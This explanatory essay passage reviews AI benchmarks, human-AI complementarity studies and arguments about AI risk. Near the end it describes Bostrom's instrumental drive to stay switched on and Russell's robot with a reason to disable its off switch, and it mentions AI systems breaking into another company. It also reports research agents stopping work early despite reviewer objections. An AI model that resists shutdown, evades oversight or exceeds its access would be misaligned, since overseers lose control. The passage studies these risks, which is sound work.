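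The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with no extra reasoning, far more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra.

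The Standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remember why they made their last move. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

Astra cost much more than the human testers. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. Astra was a substitute in the result sense but, at those prices, a poor one in the labour sense, though AI prices can change quickly.

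### Mathematics and paid work

FrontierMath uses people to set the difficulty of a test rather than to provide a score to beat. Mathematicians write problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts the best score at Tier 4's launch in July 2025 at about 5 per cent. OpenAI reports 98 per cent for Astra. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the problem set, because the research group Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, but the errors don't account for a rise this large. Since the problems come from many branches of mathematics, Astra can probably solve more of them than any one mathematician could. But Astra was given problems that someone already knew had answers, which is often not the case in research.

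Other tests use tasks from paid work. For GDPval (2025), OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, they judged the best model's work to be as good as the expert's or better in just under half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported a figure of about 71 per cent for its model GPT-5.2.

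The Remote Labor Index (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. An agent passes a project if a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of the projects.

These figures predate Astra, so they are a poor guide to what the newest models can do, but the gap between them is still informative. A GDPval task comes with instructions and reference files and usually ends in a document or a spreadsheet. A freelance project can involve several kinds of software and files that have to work together, and a client may reject it over one corrupt file. Models can therefore match experts on many separate tasks while failing at nearly all complete freelance projects.

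### Research questions without a known answer

Research is hard to grade automatically because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but human reviewers are inconsistent. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data, as might happen if a bank's loan applicants changed during a recession. Each agent had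 six days, $3,000 for use of the model and a separate budget for computing.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier work, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Even specialists had underestimated the agents. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

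Yet the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent looking for a detector discarded six approaches in the first fourteen hours. It then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy", because the failure of a few methods doesn't show that every method must fail.

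AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms during the work. The agents added caveats in response but did not change direction, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the model used up its budget in just over two days, but most of the other failings recurred.

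Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and disclose that some of the core team had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because the original authors had worked for months and no researcher attempted the same questions from scratch in six days. Such a researcher might also have failed, but probably would not have stopped early with most of the money left.

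### Fixed limits and replaced experts

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is evidence against the claim that AI reasoning has reached a fixed limit. In the spring of 2026, the foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that AI models' reasoning depended on their knowledge of a subject, whereas human reasoning did not. It described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations as "still well outside our reach". It also expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even in games they solved, but within six months Astra needed fewer actions than people.

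A defender of fixed limits could reply that Astra's developers may have trained it on large numbers of similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier tests. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours, although nothing in the prompt mentioned it. The foundation kept the games Astra played private and designed them to differ from the public ones, but that doesn't rule out training on similar games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings. They are also a limited test of whether models can combine concepts in new ways, an ability that is structurally limited according to Microsoft's summary of the extension view. Astra combined unfamiliar rules successfully, but only in small artificial worlds.

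The rejected papers are better evidence of a weakness in open-ended work, but they show what Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did in mid-2026, and Astra might do better. Forecasts of progress have also been too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes on tasks that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. The same group's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028.

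Claims that AI already replaces experts make the opposite mistake. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR (2026) adds that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. Some work is also worth automating only if the machine succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. A legal translator whose clients sue over one bad clause in fifty needs that kind of reliability. A 50 per cent horizon doesn't show whether a machine is that reliable, and METR would need about 300 varied tasks of each length to measure a 99 per cent horizon.

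### Outside the human scale

A test based on what people can do gives a machine little or no credit for abilities people lack. The foundation discards any game that fewer than two of its ten testers finish, so a system that could solve the discarded games would score no higher. Astra at maximum effort used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, but the total score can't exceed 100 per cent. Time horizons have a similar gap, because METR can't time people on a task that none of them can complete and has to rely on a researcher's guess.

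The horizon also doesn't account for how many copies of a model can work at once. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. This makes sense for measuring difficulty, but a person would need about six months of full-time work to solve them all, while a thousand copies of a model could do it in an hour or less. A person who then spent ten minutes checking each answer would need a month.

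Machines also fail at things that no competent person would get wrong, and these failures can raise a model's 50 per cent horizon on METR's curve. As an experiment, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the record, yet the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, which raised its estimate for long tasks. The 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

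A person's success at hard tasks is usually good evidence that they can do easy ones. A human translator who can handle a forty-page contract can surely copy its delivery date, but a machine that can translate the contract may still get the date wrong.

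## Experiments with people who work with AI

METR's time horizons and the ARC games compare machines with people who work without them. In most workplaces, people use a machine for part of a job and do the rest themselves. Handing over one part can change the rest. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the rest.

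### The Fitts list and its critics

In 1951, ten psychologists and engineers under the editorship of Paul Fitts wrote a report on the future of American air traffic control. It contained eleven statements about what people and machines did better, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
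|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning and calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

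On a literal reading of Fitts's list, an engineer should give each function to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. Some entries are out of date because computers now recognize patterns and generalize from examples. Fitts's group expected the list to become outdated and wrote that they could not foresee what machines people would build.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, raised an objection that would apply even to an up-to-date list. MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills, so it doesn't just move a fixed quantity of work from one column to the other. For example, a translator who starts revising machine drafts writes less but has to get better at noticing errors in fluent text. A list that compares her with the machine at translating doesn't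 show how good she is at this new task.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a simple and mostly accurate account of which functions engineers automate. They also note that the 1951 report warned against assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it failed. It also predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their skill at flying by hand, so the critics were partly repeating Fitts. But engineers mostly used the list without the warnings, and by 1962 Fitts thought it "trivial and somewhat misleading". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that researchers in his field wanted from the start to make people perform as reliably as the machines they compared them with.

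Dekker and Woods would replace the question of what people and machines should each do with "How do we make them get along together?" That question is useful, but an engineer still has to decide which functions to automate.

### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how the operators who remain in an automated industrial plant end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them, but have to leave them whatever the designers can't work out how to automate. The operators' tasks usually include watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails.

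Taking over from an automated system is hard for someone who has only been watching it. Experienced operators can move an industrial plant to a new level of output smoothly and in few steps, while beginners overshoot and undershoot the target. This skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator can become a beginner again, and she has to take over just when the plant is behaving unusually. She also lacks recent knowledge of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn how it was behaving.

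Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is that if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". Her remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and computers that make decisions by methods and at a speed people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending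 on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies, and reviewing a contract is different from watching a steady dial. The problem of checking a better judge still applies, but such checking is sometimes possible. People can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have produced, as when they check a completed crossword, and they may have information that the machine lacks.

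### When a person and an AI do better together

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. It is a stricter standard than augmentation, which only requires the person to do better with the AI than without it.

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time and an AI does so 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Their answers then fall into four groups:

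| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72% | 8% |
| Person wrong | 18% | 2% |

The person and the AI disagree in 26 per cent of cases, with the AI right in 18 per cent and the person right in 8 per cent. If the person has the final say, the pair gets the 72 per cent of cases where both are right, plus the disagreements she settles correctly. To beat the AI's 90 per cent, she has to settle more than 18 ÷ 26, or 69 per cent, of the disagreements correctly. If she always accepts the AI's answer, she settles exactly that share correctly, and the pair does no better than the AI alone. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would lower the pair's accuracy to 85 per cent, and perfect judgement would raise it to 98 per cent.

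A better AI makes her task harder. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time and she hasn't improved, she has to settle more than 96 per cent of the disagreements correctly for the pair to beat the AI. It also matters whether her errors are independent of the AI's. If she gets wrong every question that the AI gets wrong, the pair can't beat the AI, however well she settles disagreements.

### Counting the same evidence twice

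Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled what happens when a person and an AI rely partly on the same information. For example, a surveyor estimating the price of a house might ask an AI for its estimate. She has walked through the rooms, and the AI has records of thousands of sales, but both have read an advertisement that overstates the floor area. Both estimates are therefore too high, yet she becomes more confident because they agree, a mistake that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

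In the model, a person's or an AI's precision measures how closely their information pins down the true value. Let p be the precision of what anyone would know beforehand, h that of the person's own information and a that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The average squared error is 1 ÷ (p + h) for the person alone and 1 ÷ (p + a) for the AI alone. For a person who combines the two estimates and ignores the overlap, it is

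1 ÷ T + 2λa ÷ T², where T = p + h + a

The last term is the cost of the overlap, and it disappears if λ is zero. The formula produces two thresholds. If λ is below ½, any AI helps the person, however weak it is. Above ½, the AI helps only if

a > (p + h)(2λ − 1)

The AI alone does better than the person with the AI once

a > [h − 2λp + √((h − 2λp)² + 8λh(p + h))] ÷ 4λ

Suppose p and h are both 1 and the person already has 60 per cent of the AI's information. The AI makes her less accurate if its precision is below 0.4. Between 0.4 and about 1.21, the two together do best. Above 1.21, the AI does best alone. The table shows the average squared error at a point in each range, with a column for a person who correctly accounts for the overlap.

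| AI's precision | Person alone | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | AI alone | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.833 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.500 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.400 | 0.397 |

In this model, a person who allows for the overlap always does at least as well as the AI. When replacing her is the better choice, the reason is that she misuses the AI's advice, not that she lacks ability. If the overlap in this example is more than 75 per cent, a person who ignores it can never do better with the AI than the more accurate of the two would do alone.

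Independent evidence, by contrast, can be far more informative when combined. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed the patient and flags the disease, the chance that she has it is 6.5 per cent. If both flag it independently, the chance is 83 per cent, which may be enough to justify treatment.

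Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually outperforms assistance if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. This also requires the AI to have access to enough information. If a surveyor learns something important from the smell of a cellar that no AI can detect, the AI's precision may stop rising before it reaches the threshold. The model also assumes that people know exactly how accurate they and the AI are, so the people in the model use advice better than most real people do. The model can explain why assistance fails, but it can't yet predict where, because nobody has measured the overlap across real occupations.

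### A meta-analysis and what came after it

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which is called augmentation. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations, so on average there was no complementarity.

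The outcome depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better, but adding people reduced it by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. This fits the yes-or-no example, where the weaker partner does harm unless she is good at telling which disagreements she is right about. Combinations also did worse at choosing between options than at creating something, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

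Most of these experiments used AI systems much weaker than those of 2026, often on simple tasks such as classifying images. Later studies used stronger models and more realistic work, and mainly add evidence about how to present the AI's help. In a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues (2026), people relied on AI more appropriately when it showed search results and evidence without its verdict. Xu and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of task and found that seeing the model's answers led people to rely on it too much on the questions where its confidence was lowest, which is where people could have helped most. The average loss in the meta-analysis therefore isn't fixed, but better models haven't removed it.

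### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias can make a person give up a correct judgement because a machine recommends something else. It can also stop her from forming a judgement at all. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this second pattern "cognitive surrender".

Three experiments with 1,372 people used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and a wrong one to others. They consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when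 it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it made errors.

In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Accuracy improved, but wrong advice still led to mistakes. In these experiments, people often failed to catch errors in puzzles that need only a minute's thought and no special knowledge. Following a chatbot that is usually right can still be sensible, and because the researchers planted the errors, the experiments don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary life.

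### Learning less and losing skill

People who work well with AI today may be less able to work without it later. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In mathematics lessons, some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

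Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students who had no AI, but 17 per cent lower in the exam, which they all took without AI. Those with the tutoring version scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam. The researchers assigned classes to the three conditions at random, so this is good evidence that the ordinary chatbot reduced learning. Many of its users had simply asked it for the answer.

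These students failed to gain a skill, whereas deskilling is the loss of a skill that someone already has. The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They counted only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

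If the AI caused this fall, it cut experienced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth within months. But the study was observational. Doctors' workloads might have changed, or the patients examined without AI after its introduction might have differed from earlier patients in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention when the system was off, which would be easier to reverse. A trial could separate these explanations by giving the system to randomly chosen doctors and later testing all the doctors without it on the same recorded examinations.

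Both studies measure individuals, so neither tests the model of knowledge collapse by Acemoglu and colleagues.

### People and AI as joint judges of AI

People increasingly use one AI to help them oversee another. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may miss errors in long or technical answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and AI together judge such material better than either does alone. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions. Some questions were about whether an AI had lied or whether a plan for a household robot was unsafe, and others were about facts, bias or reasoning. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the human answer.

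People without help were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3 per cent. Their errors were quite different. Only the people were right on 12.7 per cent of the questions, and only Sonnet on 15.5 per cent, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent. Pairing people with an AI offered more room for improvement than pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini, because the two models made more of the same mistakes.

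Shi and colleagues tried two ways of helping the raters. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

| | No help | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
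| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |
| Accuracy on detailed unsafe robot plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but with help, people agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they corrected far fewer of its errors. This makes oversight worse, because a reviewer who only confirms an AI's correct answers adds no protection. The figures imply that of 1,000 unsafe plans, unaided raters would miss about 103, while those with Sonnet's help would miss about 188.

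How the assistance worked explains part of this. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96 per cent of the answers, so raters mostly reviewed its work. With Sonnet's list, people seldom picked the correct answer when Sonnet had ranked it below a wrong one. On questions about lying, only 11 per cent of those who picked from the list did so, even though they couldn't see the ranking.

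Shi and colleagues also left people's answers alone and used a rule to choose between the person's answer and the AI's, usually according to how confident each was. By their figures, the rule only had to choose correctly on more than 55 per cent of the questions that exactly one of them got right (15.5 ÷ 28.2) to beat the better of the two alone. But confidence was a poor guide to which was right, and across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and partner, even the rule that did best on the test questions scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two.

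The 78.0 per cent may also overstate the possible gain. On a yes-or-no question, random guessing corrects half of an AI's errors on average, so some of the raters' successes were probably luck, and no rule could pick those out. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent, because people can add little where AI is almost always right. They rejected one task, finding hidden flaws in computer code, because the model already scored 95.8 per cent.

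The comparison between assisted and unassisted raters has weaknesses too. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the results. The unaided figure for robot plans comes from only 11 raters. Accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26 points with Sonnet's list, but the assistant had no web search, while the version of Sonnet used for comparison did. The raters were crowd workers, and a security engineer who reviews code every day might resist wrong advice better. The drop in corrections is still large, and it appeared with both methods and both models.

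Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without the AI's verdict, as Jain and colleagues did, or asking for their judgement before they see the AI's. Both methods would protect the independence of people's judgement, which complementarity depends on. Neither has yet been shown to work on errors that an AI makes with high confidence. A rule that sends people only the cases where the AI has low confidence would never send them these errors.

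### Novices in a biology laboratory

In every experiment so far, the hope was that AI would make people better at what they were doing. When the task is dangerous, AI that makes people better at it is a hazard. AI models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and governments and AI companies worry that these models could help a beginner make a virus, even if they couldn't replace a virologist in the lab.

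*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

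Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The clearest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, though this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). The AI group got further, with more of its members reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

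Records of what participants did help explain the small effect. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave the wrong genetic sequences and materials for a task that involved assembling DNA. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because videos show the hand movements. The models were therefore not a substitute for a teacher in the lab, despite their high score on a written test.

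The trial is much better evidence than a benchmark of what beginners could do with AI in mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a serious increase in risk. Only nine people completed the central tasks, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The participants were also students working fixed hours, whereas a determined group could take longer, hire help or include someone with experience. The models are now out of date, and a repeat with current ones would need at least 500 participants to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent.

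## Arguments about risk that depend on how AI is described

The biology trial dealt with the danger that people might use AI to do harm. Other arguments about serious harm depend more on what AI is. People who see AI as a replacement for humans fear different harms than those who see it as a tool or a rival.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument that relies most on replacement. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also simply because the systems need their labour and thought. If machines do the work better, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded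 by taxes on their wages.

The argument has two further premises about why people might not stop this. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to shape laws and public opinion in favour of AI. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the power to command resources or influence events, even if no AI system plots against them and every system does what its developers intend.

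In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Suppose that output grows tenfold while their share falls to 14 per cent. People can buy twice as much as before, but their spending directs a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI companies' demand also triples the price of land and energy, people can afford a third less of both than they could before the growth. That would be a step towards absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

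The argument depends on AI replacing human labour in nearly all kinds of work, whether or not it thinks as people do. The American payroll records show no replacement on this scale, since total employment grew even in the occupations most exposed to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ from earlier machines because it may also take over the new tasks that displaced workers would otherwise move to.

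One serious objection is that people's voting and legal rights don't depend only on their labour. A retired woman can vote and receives a pension, although no employer needs her, and courts enforce her rights because the law grants them. But she lives among workers who expect to retire one day and want pensions to continue, and no country has yet had a population whose work nobody needed.

Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because their governments can live on income that doesn't come from citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. So such income doesn't by itself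 end representation, particularly where representation came first. The test is only partial because even oil states need people as soldiers, police and officials.

The jobs of soldiers and government clerks may matter more to the argument than the rest of the economy. A president who wants to ignore a lost election needs them to cooperate, and they can refuse. If machines did their work, nobody could refuse. A country could guard against this by keeping people in a fairly small number of posts, even if machines did most other work.

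Replacing workers with AI would first lead to Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap, in which the machines' owners gain power over other people. Kulveit and colleagues add that the owners may then lose control, because AI systems will make decisions too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. Yet shareholders already own companies whose daily decisions they can't follow, but keep some control because they can dismiss the managers. The argument needs a reason why owners couldn't dismiss an AI system in the same way.

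Governments can also impose the same rules on every competitor at once, as they did when they banned child labour, though this is harder across countries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, but only after its own systems had broken into another company. A slow change that makes most people richer might never give anyone such an obvious reason to stop.

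### Responsibility for the whole system

The extension view leads to a different account of safety. Microsoft argues that a model extends patterns in human language without being answerable to the world, so trustworthy behaviour has to come from the system around it, including the software that constrains, checks and monitors the model. The people who build the system remain responsible for its behaviour and cannot delegate that responsibility to a model or share it with one.

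The conclusion about responsibility is mostly right, but it doesn't depend on where AI came from or whether it has intentions. A dog has intentions, but its owner still has to pay when it bites the postman. An employee can share the blame with her employer because she can understand a rule, pay damages or lose her job. Nobody can hold a model to account in these ways, even one with goals of its own. The people who deploy a model are also responsible, along with its builders. For example, a translation agency that gives a model access to its clients' inboxes has made a choice that the model's developer may know nothing about.

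The conclusion about system safety also doesn't depend on the claim that AI lacks intentions, and accepting that claim could even make systems less safe in practice. Microsoft writes that the most immediate risks don't come from human-like intentions. But a chess program can find the weak point in an opponent's defence without human-like intentions. Engineers who expect a model to make only accidental errors may put their safeguards in the right place but make them too weak to stop a model that searches for gaps.

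### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want safeguards outside the model, but they base their case on the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't mean that AI will have little effect. They use it to reject the idea of AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They describe today's AI as normal technology, predict that it will remain so for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it that way.

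The prediction depends on the difference between inventing a technology and reorganizing work around it. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. Large gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are costly, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A company can keep a very capable system under control by limiting its access, monitoring it and extending its permissions only as it proves reliable.

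oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that their forecast for the labour market in 2035 is probably closer to right than wrong, but that they have asked the wrong question. She thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. In the version of *AI is not normal technology* on the forum LessWrong, she also calls it a non sequitur to conclude from gradual effects that AI is normal. The logical point is sound, because a technology could spread slowly at first and later do things that no earlier technology did. But it doesn't show that AI will do so, and she accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for other reasons.

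"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, over drastic measures designed for superintelligence. Those measures could make things worse if AI turns out to be normal, but resilience may not be enough if it doesn't. A review in the law journal Jotwell adds that the paper's argument gives no reason to oppose laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs, which is easy to forget when AI is called "normal technology."

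Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on widespread use. A system can do damage inside the laboratory that built it, before any customer adopts it.

### Capable pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom based his argument on the goals a capable system might pursue. His first premise is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have good goals. His second is that many goals give a machine reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and staying switched on. In his best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips turns everything it can reach into paper clips. If developers can't reliably give a machine the goals they intend, and can't correct it once it becomes powerful, it could cause a catastrophe without hating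 people.

The argument assumes that AI is an agent that can find ways around obstacles. It doesn't depend on AI replacing people, because what it describes could happen without anyone losing a job. Calling such an AI a "rival" is slightly misleading, because it competes with people only when they stand in its way or control something it can use.

Stuart Russell, whose textbook treats rational action as the aim of AI research, gives an everyday example in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot that has to fetch the coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically why this might help.

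Suppose the furniture maker's agent has drafted a letter objecting to the delivery clause. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that she would welcome the letter, an outcome with a value of 10, and a 40 per cent chance that the letter would lose her the contract, an outcome with a value of −12. Sending the letter at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. If the agent waits for her decision and she judges correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops the letter when it would hurt her. An agent that works for her benefit therefore has a reason to let her stop the letter.

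That reason to wait disappears if the agent is certain about what she wants, or if she makes the wrong choice more than 44 per cent of the time. If the letter is in English, which she can't read, she may be wrong almost half the time. The result also describes an idealized machine. Developers train today's agents largely by rewarding them for completing tasks, which gives the agents no such reason to wait.

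Bostrom's premise that almost any goal is possible leaves open which goals training will produce, and language models pick up many human scruples from their training text. The pressure to gain resources, his other premise, applies most clearly to a system that pursues one goal consistently for a long time, and much less to a chatbot that translates a contract and stops. The argument therefore becomes more relevant as agents work longer and with fewer interruptions.

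### Building tools instead of agents

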